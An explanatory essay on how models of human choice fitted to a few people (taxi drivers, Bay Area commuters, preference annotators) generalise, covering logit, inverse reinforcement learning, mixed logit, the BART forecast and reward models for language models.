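# Generalising models of human choice from a few observed people

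## What is inferred, from whom, and how it is tested

A model of human choice gives the probability that a person will choose each available option. Researchers fit these models to people's observed decisions. Economists use them to forecast demand, psychologists to describe judgement, and computer scientists to build machines that act on people's behalf. A model fitted to the decisions of a few dozen people may be used to predict the choices of thousands or millions of others who were never observed, or to act for them.

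In navigation software, for example, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the routes of 25 taxi drivers, recorded over three months and more than 100,000 miles, to estimate how strongly they avoid each kind of road and turn. The researchers fitted one model to 80% of the pooled trips and tested it on the other 20%. Over 55,725 decisions at intersections, the model predicted the driver's actual turn 93.2% of the time. The best older method, which looked up what drivers had done before at the same spot, was right 86.2% of the time.

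The researchers intended their device for ordinary motorists, who they believed take less efficient routes than cab drivers and visit fewer places. They also had evidence that motorists disagree about routes. When they asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar points, no route got more than eight votes at any time of day or in snow. The 93.2% figure comes from 25 cab drivers, and the researchers fitted and tested the model on the same drivers.

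A few companies do not have a shortage of data. Google fitted a route model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, believe this is the largest published application of its kind. Laboratories, survey teams and firms that pay people to compare chatbot answers must work with far less data.

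### Rewards and choice rules

Like most models of choice, the taxi model combines a reward function with a choice rule. The reward function assigns each option a number, which economists call utility, for how much a person wants it. The choice rule converts these numbers into the probabilities of choosing each option.

The conversion has to leave room for chance. If everyone always took the option with the highest reward, one odd decision would refute the model, and people make odd decisions constantly. Train (2009), in *Logit*, divides the utility of an option into a part that the researcher can calculate, once a few parameters are known, and a remainder that the researcher cannot see and treats as random. Suppose the remainders are independent across options and follow the extreme-value or Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability of choosing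 A then comes out as

P(A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + …]

where r is the calculable part of the reward and the sum runs over every option on offer. Economists call this the logit rule and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. Three routes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Under the logit formula, the odds between two options never depend on what else is available, an awkward property that McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* discusses for people choosing a home. If a driver likes the motorway and a back road equally, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If we add a second motorway route that differs by a single exit, it gives each of the three routes one third, although a real driver would probably still take the back road half the time. McFadden's nested models relax this property by grouping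 options that people see as similar.

With two options the rule depends only on the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being chosen; an option whose reward is higher by 1 has a probability of 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has a probability of 0.88. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and developers of language models now rely on it heavily. They ask people, called annotators, which of two responses is better, then train a network, called a reward model, to give scores that make the annotators' picks as probable as possible. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice back to older models of perception and of urban transport. Adding 5 to every score would change no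 prediction, so only differences in reward are identifiable, meaning that enough data would settle them uniquely (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Inverse reinforcement learning

A taxi route is a chain of decisions in which each turn determines which roads the driver can take next. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a known reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total reward over such a chain. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

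Arora and Doshi (2018) define the inference problem formally in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A demonstrator, either a person or a simulated expert, supplies the behaviour. The researcher typically knows which states the demonstrator can be in, which actions are available in each state, and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The researcher also has a record of the states the demonstrator passed through and the action taken in each. The problem is to find the reward function that best explains this record.

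For the taxi drivers, the states were more than 300,000 road segments and the actions were more than 900,000 possible moves between them. Each segment had a cost, a weighted sum of features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and sharpness of turn. A route's probability was proportional to exp(−cost), which is the logit rule applied to whole routes, with reward as the negative of cost. Fitting adjusted the weights until the model's routes contained, on average, the same amount of each feature as the drivers' routes. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model should match those totals on average over the same trips. Many sets of probabilities meet that condition, and Ziebart and colleagues chose the one that spreads probability most evenly (the maximum-entropy solution), which gives the exponential form. Rawat and Rust show that economists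 reached the same formula independently, mostly to predict the effects of policies.

A reward function still applies when the surroundings change, whereas a rule copied from what the demonstrator does in each state tends to fail. When a road jams, for example, its reward falls, and the taxi model shifts its predictions to other roads without refitting. However, many reward functions fit the same few demonstrations. Arora and Doshi note that even a reward of zero everywhere fits, since it makes every action equally good.

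### Overfitting to choices and overfitting to people

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in the observed data, so that its predictions fail on new data. The taxi model could easily overfit because it had so many features. Besides the general features, every road segment had its own feature, and further copies of features applied only at certain hours or on certain days. If a driver went down a side street one Tuesday evening to buy coffee, a model with enough features could record this as a liking for that street on weekday evenings. Ziebart and colleagues warned that with enough features their model might reproduce the demonstrated routes exactly.

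A model can also overfit to the people. Even if the researchers had removed every accidental pattern of this sort and knew the tastes of their 25 drivers perfectly, they would know only the tastes of people who had spent an average of 12.9 years in the job and had all lived in the area for at least 15 years. Another 100,000 miles of data from the same cabs would improve the model of these drivers but add no information about anyone else.

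The best early measurement of this second kind of overfitting comes from a neighbouring problem. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied test questions that paid workers had written for language models. In one collection, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. The researchers trained a model on some of the questions and tested it either on a random selection of the rest or on questions by five writers excluded from training. They repeated this for five such groups of writers, and each time accuracy was lower on the unseen writers than on the random selection, by 12 to 23 percentage points.

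The size of the drop is uncertain, because the group with the 23-point fall had written only about forty questions. Harder questions might also have explained the drop, so Geva and colleagues moved a small share of a prolific writer's questions into the training set, keeping the set's size constant, and repeated this for each of the most prolific writers. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, as expected if the model had been missing the writer's habits. In a much larger collection, with 380 writers and some 400,000 examples, the same check made little difference. Writing a question is not the same as choosing between options, but a model of choice can likewise learn the habits of the few people who supply its data.

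### Three kinds of held-out data

Researchers test whether a model has overfitted by holding out some of the data during fitting and then checking how well the model predicts it, so what they can conclude depends on which data they held out.

Held-out choices are new choices by the same people. The taxi study tested its model on such choices, and passing this test shows that the model has found something regular in how those drivers choose. The test cannot detect overfitting to the 25 drivers, because every quirk they share also appears in the test data.

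Held-out people are those whose choices were not used to fit the model. The taxi researchers could have fitted their model to 20 drivers and tested it on the other five. Success would have shown that the model predicts other cab drivers, but not that it predicts people outside that group. The test would also have been rough, because five people are a small sample of the ways in which people differ. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intra-user generalisation, which is success on new choices by known people, from inter-user generalisation, which is success across the whole population of users.

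Held-out tasks test whether a model can predict a new kind of choice, such as how drivers respond to a road toll in a city that has never had one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who has records of the coupons customers redeemed and wants to predict their response to a new offer. Correct predictions are evidence that the reward function captures what people want, beyond the regularities of one setting. Often nobody can run the test in time. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high and have barely varied. The economists inferred what Danish car buyers want from their behaviour under the high tax and simulated lower taxes, but checking those simulations would require data from a real tax cut.

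A model that passes one of these tests may still fail another. For example, it may predict strangers' choices well on familiar questions but predict its own demonstrators' choices poorly on unfamiliar ones.

Accuracy measures how often people chose the option that the model rated most probable, but ignores how high that probability was. The average log probability that the model gave to the actual choice takes this into account. The taxi model scored −0.201 on this measure, equivalent to giving the driver's actual turn a probability of about 0.82 each time, compared with 0.73 for the best older method and 0.46 for guessing.

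### More people or more answers

Suppose a survey team wants to know how often people in some population choose A over B. The team draws m people at random and asks each of them n such questions. Each person has a personal probability of choosing A, and these probabilities vary from person to person; call their variance the between-person variance, τ². One person's answers vary too, partly because people contradict themselves, and the average of that variation is the within-person variance, σ². If each answer is independent once the person is given, the team's estimate of the population average has variance

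τ²/m + σ²/(m·n)

Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. More answers from the same people shrink only the second term.

In an example with τ² = 0.01 and σ² = 0.24, the population chooses A half the time on average, and each person's probability of choosing A is typically about 0.1 above or below one half. The team can collect 10,000 answers and may divide them in several ways.

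| People | Answers each | Between-person part | Within-person part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000024 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000024 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.000024 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000024 | 0.005 |

With ten people, almost all the error comes from which ten were sampled, so the standard error would stay at 0.032 even with a million answers from each. A team that treated all 10,000 answers as independent, ignoring who gave them, would report a standard error of 0.005, about six times too small.

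Barreto and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, proved a matching result for reward models. They looked at a model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts a comparison, and at the gap between its average loss on the raters' data and its average loss over the whole population of users. (Their raters are annotators.) With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(W/n + B))] / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ)

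Here B is the variance of the average loss from one rater to the next, and W is the average variance of the loss within a rater. As n grows, W/n approaches zero and the bound settles at a constant above zero. As m grows, the bound falls to zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√m. With B = 0.01, W = 0.24 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.274 for ten raters with 1,000 examples each, and 0.273 if those ten have unlimited examples. For a thousand raters with ten examples each, it is 0.017.

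An upper bound on the gap can stop falling while the gap itself keeps shrinking. We know that the gap also levels off because its variance is B/m + W/(m·n), and no number of examples per rater removes B/m. If all raters had the same average loss, B would be zero and unlimited examples per rater would close the gap, even though the bound's formula would still give a positive number.

The proof assumes that raters are independent random draws from the population of users, that each rater's examples are also independent draws, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the model was chosen before the data came in. For a model fitted to the same data, Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound, which loosens as the range of models the fitting could have picked grows. The assumption about random raters is the hardest to meet in practice, since annotators are people who applied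 for the work and Ziebart's drivers all drove for Yellow Cab.

For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with a single example from each rater. Barreto and colleagues concede that this may not be feasible. With only one answer per person, a team also could not tell τ² from σ², because differences between people would be indistinguishable from inconsistency within each person.

Observing more people does not settle what a single reward function for everybody should represent. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a proof that one Bradley–Terry model, fitted to the pooled comparisons of people who want different things, ranks options by how often they win (the Borda rule of voting theory). This ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward, even with unlimited data. If six people in ten prefer A by a reward of 2 and the other four prefer B by 10,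 A wins about 53% of comparisons. The pooled model therefore ranks A first, although B's average reward is 2.8 higher.

### Penalties, priors and partial pooling

Regularisation keeps a fitted model simple or close to a default. Ziebart and colleagues did this with a penalty, subtracting the square of every weight, multiplied by a constant λ, from the quantity that their fitting procedure maximises. A weight then moves away from zero only if the move improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. A large weight for a side street is therefore justified by a habit that shows up on hundreds of trips, but not by one coffee stop.

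The same penalty can also be read as a prior, meaning a belief about the weights held before seeing any data. If that belief is that each weight comes from a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/(2λ), the most probable weights given the data are exactly the penalised estimates. A heavy penalty amounts to a firm belief that most weights are near zero.

The default need not be zero. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise it for moving away from its earlier behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. Zeng and colleagues derive that the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The old behaviour acts as a prior. If a model used to give one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and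 the second earns 2 more in reward, a β of 1 raises the second answer's share to 45%, while a β of 4 raises it only to 15%. The penalty leaves the reward itself unchanged, but it limits the harm that a faulty reward can do, as Liu and colleagues explain, because the model has less freedom to exploit the faults.

Neither penalty does much to prevent overfitting to the particular people observed. Either one can make a model of cab drivers smoother, but the model is still based only on cab drivers' choices. Researchers commonly choose λ by trying several values on held-out data, and if those data come from the same people, they will pick the value that best predicts those people.

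Partial pooling deals with differences between people directly. Suppose the survey team now wants to predict one particular person, who has answered n questions. The person's own average has an error variance of σ²/n. The population average, used as a guess about this person, has an error variance of τ², because that is how far people typically stray from it. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives an estimate that puts weight

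n·τ² / (n·τ² + σ²)

on the person's own data and the rest on the population average. With τ² = 0.01 and σ² = 0.24 the weight is 0.17 after five answers and 0.68 after fifty, and it passes one half at 24. Someone who chose A all five times, in a population that chooses A half the time, gets an estimate of 0.59. After fifty out of fifty the estimate is 0.84. A person with no answers at all gets the population average.

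The weight depends on how much people differ. If personal probabilities typically differed from the average by 0.2, τ² would be 0.04 and σ² would be 0.21, and five answers would already have a weight of 0.49. A team therefore needs a decent estimate of τ², which requires at least two answers from each of many people.

Partial pooling also pulls everyone's estimate towards the same centre, which may not match anyone. If half the people in a population choose A 40% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time, the population has the same average and the same τ² as the one above, but nobody in it has a personal probability of 0.5. A newcomer with few answers still gets an estimate near 0.5. Some reward models avoid the single centre by building each person's reward from shared components, so a newcomer's answers only have to set the weights on those components.

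## Forecasting rail use from a sample of commuters

In the early 1970s the San Francisco Bay Area was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Daniel McFadden, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to test whether a logit model fitted to commuters who had never ridden BART could forecast how many would. His group surveyed people before trains ran across the bay, fitted a model to their journeys to work, and went back in 1975 to see how people were travelling. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002), an excerpt from his Nobel address, reports that the model forecast BART's share of journeys to work as 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. The official forecast had been about 15%.

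The official figure was loosely based on a gravity model, the standard tool of the time. A gravity model divides a city into zones and assumes that traffic between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. It averages over details such as whether a commuter has a car, and it is little help in forecasting the use of a railway that does not exist yet. McFadden modelled individual commuters instead.

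### A value for each minute

McFadden's paper for a 1976 seminar, in Brown's *Emerging Transportation Planning Methods* (1978), sets out the model. The sample was 771 commuters in 1973, of whom 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 went to a bus by car. From their choices the group estimated 22 coefficients, some for household characteristics, such as the number of cars per driver, and others for features of the journey. A minute of walking lowered utility by 0.069 and a minute aboard a bus by 0.026, counted over the round trip. Under the logit rule, ten extra minutes of walking halved the odds of choosing a journey, since exp(−0.69) is 0.50, while ten extra minutes on the bus cut them by about a quarter. Given the weight on cost, a minute of walking lowered utility as much as losing 2.4 minutes' wages.

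These weights let the model cover BART. A train journey also consists of a walk, a wait, a ride and a fare, which the group could calculate from a computer simulation of the transport network. They applied the old weights to get each commuter's utility for BART, then entered it into the logit formula as extra terms in the denominator.

The model also had a constant for each way of travelling, which stood for everything the group had not measured, such as comfort or privacy. The group could not estimate BART's constants from choices made in 1973, so it used the constant for driving to a bus for driving to a BART station, and the constant for walking to a bus for the other ways of using BART. McFadden disliked such constants. He argued that a person's utility depends on what a journey is like, not on the label "bus", so a constant is a sign that some attribute is missing from the data.

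### What the forecast got right

The 6.3% excludes BART trips that begin with a walk to the station. Kenneth Train, who worked on the same project, published the full forecasts in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). Commuters could reach a station by car, by bus or on foot, and the model forecast that 7.5% would walk there and take the train. Only four people in the 1975 sample, or 0.6%, did so. Train then removed these four people and the option of walking to BART, and recalculated the shares. McFadden's papers report this second set of forecasts.

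| Journey to work | Forecast, all options (%) | Actual (%) | Forecast, no walking to BART (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Car, shared | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, reached by car or bus | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |

With every option included, the forecast share for BART was 12.3%, closer to the official forecast of 15% than to the actual share of 6.8%.

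To find out what had gone wrong, Train fitted new models to the 1975 choices. He found no significant evidence that commuters valued a minute of walking, waiting or riding differently for BART than for the bus. However, the constant for walking to BART, which the group had set to zero as for the bus, came out well below zero. Something unmeasured was putting people off, and data on bus passengers could not have revealed it. The group had also forecast too many bus passengers because it built its 1975 network from a plan for 1980 that had more bus lines, which made the walk to the bus too short. McFadden later said that the team had been "right for the wrong reasons".

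The match between 6.3% and 6.2% was also partly luck. The 6.2% was 39 people out of 631, so as an estimate for all commuters it has a standard error of about one percentage point. The forecast was even less certain, with a standard error of 2.4 points for reaching BART by car alone. McFadden's seminar paper concedes that the forecast was more accurate than these errors gave reason to expect, and that the old model failed a statistical test of whether it explained the 1975 data.

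A model can also predict a total accurately without predicting well which people make it up. The figures in the same paper imply that the model gave the 39 BART passengers an average probability of 29% of taking BART, against 5% for everyone else. These probabilities were some guide to who would switch, but they could not have identified most of the passengers.

BART was a held-out task because the option was new, but it is less clear whether the people were new. McFadden recalls interviewing the same people again in 1975, whereas Train describes a sample of workers taken after BART opened. To the extent that the two samples overlapped, the test provides little evidence about how well the model predicts the choices of people who had not been observed before.

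### Red buses and blue buses

Train also suspected the logit rule itself. The example of the second motorway route shows a property of that rule called independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the standard illustration, which Bierlaire works through in *Nested logit models*, a blue bus is added that differs from the existing red bus only in its paint, and the logit rule wrongly cuts the car's predicted share from one half to one third.

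BART was a new form of public transport competing with buses, so one would expect the same mistake to inflate the forecast for public transport. With all options included, the forecast was 37% too high. Train also tried two models without the IIA property, in which commuters first choose whether to drive alone, share a car or take public transport, and then choose which kind of public transport to take. Their forecasts were still 35% and 22% too high. IIA may have contributed to the error, but most of it remained in the models without IIA.

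IIA was also useful to the group, because it let them add BART to the formula without estimating anything new. McFadden's seminar paper shows that IIA causes much less error once a model separates people with different tastes. Suppose that shoppers split evenly between the city centre and a mall to the east, and that a similar mall opens to the north. The centre should keep its 50%, but a single logit gives it 33%. Now suppose that women choose the east mall 95% of the time and men choose the centre 95% of the time. A separate logit for each group leaves the centre with 2.6% of the women and 90.5% of the men, or 46.5% overall. Each logit still has the IIA property, but the error falls from 17 percentage points to 3.5.

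### One average commuter

Differences in taste matter even when there are only two options. Suppose that half of all commuters take the train with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Rail's share is 50%, so a logit model that treats everyone as an average commuter gives rail and car equal utility. The railway then improves, adding 1 to its utility for everyone, about the effect of 15 minutes less walking in McFadden's model. In the logit model, the average commuter's probability of taking the train rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%.

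The real commuters respond less than the pooled logit predicts. For the first half, the difference in utility rises from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 to 3.2, which raises the probability of choosing rail from 0.90 to 0.96. For the other half, the difference rises from −2.2 to −1.2, and the probability from 0.10 to 0.23. The true share is the average of the two new probabilities, 60%. The pooled logit gives everyone an initial probability of 0.5, where a small change in utility has the largest effect, but nobody in this population starts near 0.5.

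A team that had already seen some commuters face the improvement might avoid this error. Fitting a pooled logit to their choices would give an effect of 0.39 instead of 1, and the forecast would be the correct 60%. But the 0.39 is specific to this mix of people and this size of improvement. If the railway improved by three times as much, the pooled model would forecast 76%, while the true share would be 84%.

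An average can hide strong tastes. In *Individual-Level Parameters* (2012), Train gives the example of anglers choosing where to fish. Some like having a campground at the site and others dislike it. If the two groups balance, the average weight on campgrounds is zero, and a pooled model would make anglers look indifferent to them.

### Mixed logit

A mixed logit replaces the average person with a distribution of people. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, trace it to two papers from 1980 and write the probability of choosing option i as

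P(i) = ∫ [exp(α·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α·xⱼ)] dG(α)

Here xᵢ is the list of option i's attributes, α is one person's list of weights on them, and G is the distribution of those weights in the population. The part in square brackets is the ordinary logit for a person with weights α, and the integral averages it over everybody. In the rail example, G has two points, and the integral is the average of 0.96 and 0.23. Models with a few such points are called latent class models. G can also be continuous, such as a normal distribution with a mean and a spread to estimate.

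The integral usually has no exact solution, so researchers simulate it. They start with a trial distribution, draw many sets of weights from it, calculate the logit probability of each observed choice under every draw, and average the results. They then adjust the distribution to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If a person has made several choices, researchers multiply the probabilities of those choices under each draw before averaging, because the same weights must account for all of them. The model can then predict that someone who took the train on Monday is likely to take it on Tuesday. The fitted distribution can be the starting point for partial pooling.

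The data can hardly determine G if each person makes only one choice and everyone faces the same situation, as with the survey team's single answers. Rail's share is 50% both in a population made up of the two halves above and in one where everyone tosses a coin. Data from different situations help, because when preferences differ between people, rail's share responds less steeply to improvements than a single logit implies. But that inference depends on the logit curve being exactly the right shape for each person.

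Two choices per person are enough to distinguish the divided population from the coin-tossers easily, since 82% of people in the first would make the same choice twice, against 50% in the second. But a third population, in which 32% always take the train, 32% never do and 36% toss a coin, also gives 82%, and it still matches the divided population when each person makes three choices. The two differ once each person makes four choices. About 5% of people in the divided population would then take the train exactly twice, against 14% in the third. In a sample of 20 people, that is one person against two or three. The difference matters for forecasting because an improvement of 3 would raise rail's share to 84% in the divided population but only to 66% in the third.

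McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can come as close as one likes to any model in which people maximise a utility with a random part. The approximation may use elaborate functions of the attributes. The theorem does not show which functions or which G to choose, and the data may not identify them. However, they cite simulation studies in which a few classes were enough to capture quite complicated differences between people. In practice, a modeller with few observations will choose a convenient shape for G, and the forecasts will partly reflect that choice.

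### Moving a model to another city

Even a well-estimated distribution of tastes describes only the population it was estimated from. Talvitie and Kirshner (1978), in *Specification, Transferability and the Effect of Data Outliers*, fitted logit models to four household surveys: one from Washington, one from Minneapolis–St Paul, and two from the Bay Area, before and after BART. They concluded that the coefficients did not transfer within a region, between regions or over time, though they called their findings occasionally contradictory. McCarthy (1982), in *Further evidence on the temporal stability of disaggregate travel demand models*, also compared Bay Area commuters before and after BART, but concluded that the earlier model's coefficients carried over to the later period. He called the existing evidence on transfer inconclusive.

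Equal coefficients and good forecasts are different standards. With enough data, a statistical test will reject two sets of coefficients that differ too little to matter, and with little data it will miss large differences. McFadden's model failed its test in 1975, but the average probability it gave to the journey a commuter chose was 54%, only slightly below the 56% for the commuters it was fitted to. (Both figures exclude walking to BART.) A planner in another city needs to know how much accuracy a borrowed model loses, which economists have since measured for choices between gambles. McFadden also mentions in his seminar paper that, within the Bay Area, models like his behaved oddly when the sample was split by location or by type of family, which suggests that a single set of coefficients was already hiding differences between local groups.

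When forecasting is difficult because an option is new, asking people about it can help. McFadden thought that well-designed questions about hypothetical choices had greatly improved forecasts for new products since the 1970s. In *Stated choice for transportation demand management models*, answers to such questions predicted to within 1% how many commuters at a single workplace would switch, while models based on past behaviour came within 10%. The test covered only that workplace, so it doesn't show whether the commuters' answers would predict anyone else's behaviour.

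### Mixed logit for language models

Researchers have recently used mixed logit to train language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on annotators' comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward as the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it treats each annotator's pick as a logit choice in which the difference in reward is multiplied by a number β. β sets how sharply annotators respond to the difference, and standard DPO uses the same value, often 0.1, for every comparison. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) treats β as a draw from a distribution, which it estimates while training the language model. The paper tests lognormal and gamma distributions.

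They tested the method on two small open models, with GPT-4-Turbo judging whether each model's answers were better after preference training than before. On PRISM, a dataset built to capture differences in values among more than 1,500 annotators, Pythia-2.8B won 51.1% of the time with DPO, 59.6% with the lognormal version and 62.3% with the gamma version. On Anthropic HH, an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, it won 69.3% of the time with DPO, about two points more with the lognormal version, but only 58.2% with the gamma version. With Llama-3.2-1B, the gamma version lowered the win rate from 71.6% to 54.9%.

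Imai and colleagues found that the estimated spread of β shrank quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed wider on PRISM, and they read this as a measure of how much preferences vary in each dataset. They say the method falls back to a fixed β when preferences are uniform. If that were all that happened on Anthropic HH, the gamma version should have done about as well as DPO. It did worse, possibly because the average β fell too. In DPO, β also acts as the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, so a lower β may have let the model drift too far.

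The method covers only part of what economists use mixed logit for. Because β is always positive, the method assumes that everyone agrees on which response is better and differs only in how consistently they pick it. It therefore cannot represent the divided commuters, half of whom choose rail with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences but not their direction. Their formula also averages over β separately for each comparison, as if every comparison came from a new person. As in the earlier case with one choice per person, a wide spread of β could arise because annotators differ or because some pairs of responses are harder to judge.

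## Inferring a reward from one demonstrator and from several

Unlike the commuters in McFadden's survey, who made one choice each morning, a taxi driver makes a sequence of choices. A model that infers a reward from the driver's behaviour therefore has to account for how much the driver cares about what follows each choice. This makes the inference harder, and watching one demonstrator, for however long, is usually not enough to determine the reward fully.

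### From a reward to behaviour and back

A taxi driver works from two ranks, one at the station and one at the airport. Every half hour the driver either stays or switches to the other rank. Waiting at the station gives this driver a reward of 1 per half hour, and everything else gives 0. The driver's discount factor, γ, is 0.9, so a reward half an hour away counts for 90% of the same reward now, and a reward an hour away counts for 81%.

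Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that people follow the logit rule, with a utility that includes the future. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, set out the equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′|s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Q is the utility of an action, including the future utility it leads to, and V is the value of being in a state. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The last line is the logit rule again, with exp(V) as the denominator.

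Q and V depend on each other, so a computer starts from a guess and recalculates both until they stop changing. For this driver, being at the station is worth 0.76 more than being at the airport. At the station, staying beats switching by 1 + 0.9 × 0.76 = 1.69, so the driver stays with probability 0.84. At the airport, switching beats staying by 0.9 × 0.76 = 0.69, so the driver switches with probability 0.67.

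Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a driver's rewards from the driver's actions. The researcher starts with arbitrary rewards, works out the policy they imply, and calculates how often a driver with that policy would take each action at each rank. The researcher then raises the reward for waiting at the station if the real driver waits there more often than calculated, lowers it if the driver waits there less often, and repeats the process until the frequencies match. Ziebart and colleagues matched the taxi drivers' feature totals in the same way.

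### Many rewards fit one demonstrator

In the two-rank example there are four rewards to find, but the driver's behaviour provides only two numbers: the probability of staying at the station and the probability of staying at the airport. Rearranging the equations gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · Σ T(s′|s, a) · V(s′)

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier theorem that, for any set of values V, the formula returns a reward function that reproduces the observed policy exactly. We can therefore choose one number freely for every state. For example, the three reward functions below all make the driver stay at the station 84% of the time and leave the airport 67% of the time.

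| Reward function | Station, stay | Station, switch | Airport, stay | Airport, switch | Stays at airport in last half hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| V = 0 at both ranks | −0.17 | −1.86 | −1.09 | −0.41 | 33% |
| V = 0 at station, 10 at airport | −0.17 | −10.86 | −0.09 | 9.59 | 0% |

The choice between the three functions matters in the last half hour of a shift, when each gives a different prediction for a driver at the airport (last column). Nothing follows that half hour, so γ drops to 0 and only the immediate rewards count. In the third function, a large reward for leaving the airport and an equally large penalty for leaving the station nearly cancel over a long shift, but not at the end of one.

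More data from the same driver in mid-shift would not help distinguish the three functions, since all of them already fit perfectly. If every move in Ziebart's road network had its own reward, the model would have more than 300,000 free parameters. Making the reward depend only on features removes much of this freedom, and adding a penalty selects one of the remaining functions, but neither guarantees that the selected function is correct.

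### High rewards only where the demonstrator went

In robotics the reward function is often a neural network. Maximum-entropy training raises the network's output along the demonstrated paths and lowers it on other paths the agent takes during training. A flexible network can satisfy both demands by giving high reward very close to the demonstrated paths and uniformly low reward around them. An agent that starts near a demonstrated path will follow it, but one that starts elsewhere gets no guidance from the reward.

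In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with a dot that had to move to the centre of a plane. The four demonstrations, each five steps long, formed an X. The maximum-entropy methods learned an X-shaped reward, although a useful reward would have risen towards the centre from every direction.

Their remedy was to judge a reward by the behaviour it produces. The agent takes a training step under the current reward. The method compares the agent's actions with the demonstrator's and adjusts the reward so that the training step brings the two closer. The agent strays from the demonstrated paths while it learns, so a reward works well only if it also guides the agent back from places the demonstrator never visited. In the test with the dot, this produced a reward shaped like a smooth hill.

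The researchers then trained new agents on each learned reward, from starting points that did not overlap with the original ones. Agents trained with BC-IRL ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the centre, compared with 0.53 for adversarial IRL (AIRL), in which a network learns to tell the demonstrator's moves from the agent's and so supplies the reward. Three other maximum-entropy methods ranged from 0.36 to 1.60. Each method had only three training runs, and for two of the four alternatives to BC-IRL, including AIRL, the standard error was larger than the average. Part of the gap also came from how quickly the agents learned. All the demonstrations ended at the centre, so the ridge did lead there once an agent had found it, and with three times as much training AIRL's agents reached 0.08.

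Tests with a simulated robot arm gave stronger evidence. Szot and colleagues provided 100 demonstrations of reaching for points in a cube 20 cm wide, then trained new agents to reach for points in larger cubes. In the 25 cm cube, agents trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded every time and those trained on AIRL's succeeded 96% of the time. In the 55 cm cube, the hardest test, these rates fell to 76% and 34%. Two methods that copied the demonstrator's behaviour without passing on a reward succeeded 35% and 37% of the time there, so training on AIRL's reward worked no better than copying. These tests used new starting points and goals for the same simulated demonstrator, and the purpose of the task never changed.

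### Averaging over all the rewards that fit

BC-IRL still returns one reward out of the many that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose averaging over all of them. These rewards can be arbitrarily large, as the table suggests (we could replace the 10 with a million), so the set needs a boundary before we can average over it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that admitting only rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others, because more of the admitted rewards lead to them. They limit V and the difference between Q and V instead, and prove that each policy then corresponds to an equal share of the set.

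For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, the average is log π(a|s), as in the second row of the table, because positive and negative values of V cancel and only the observed probabilities remain. For a demonstrator who always takes the best action, the average in each visited state is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others.

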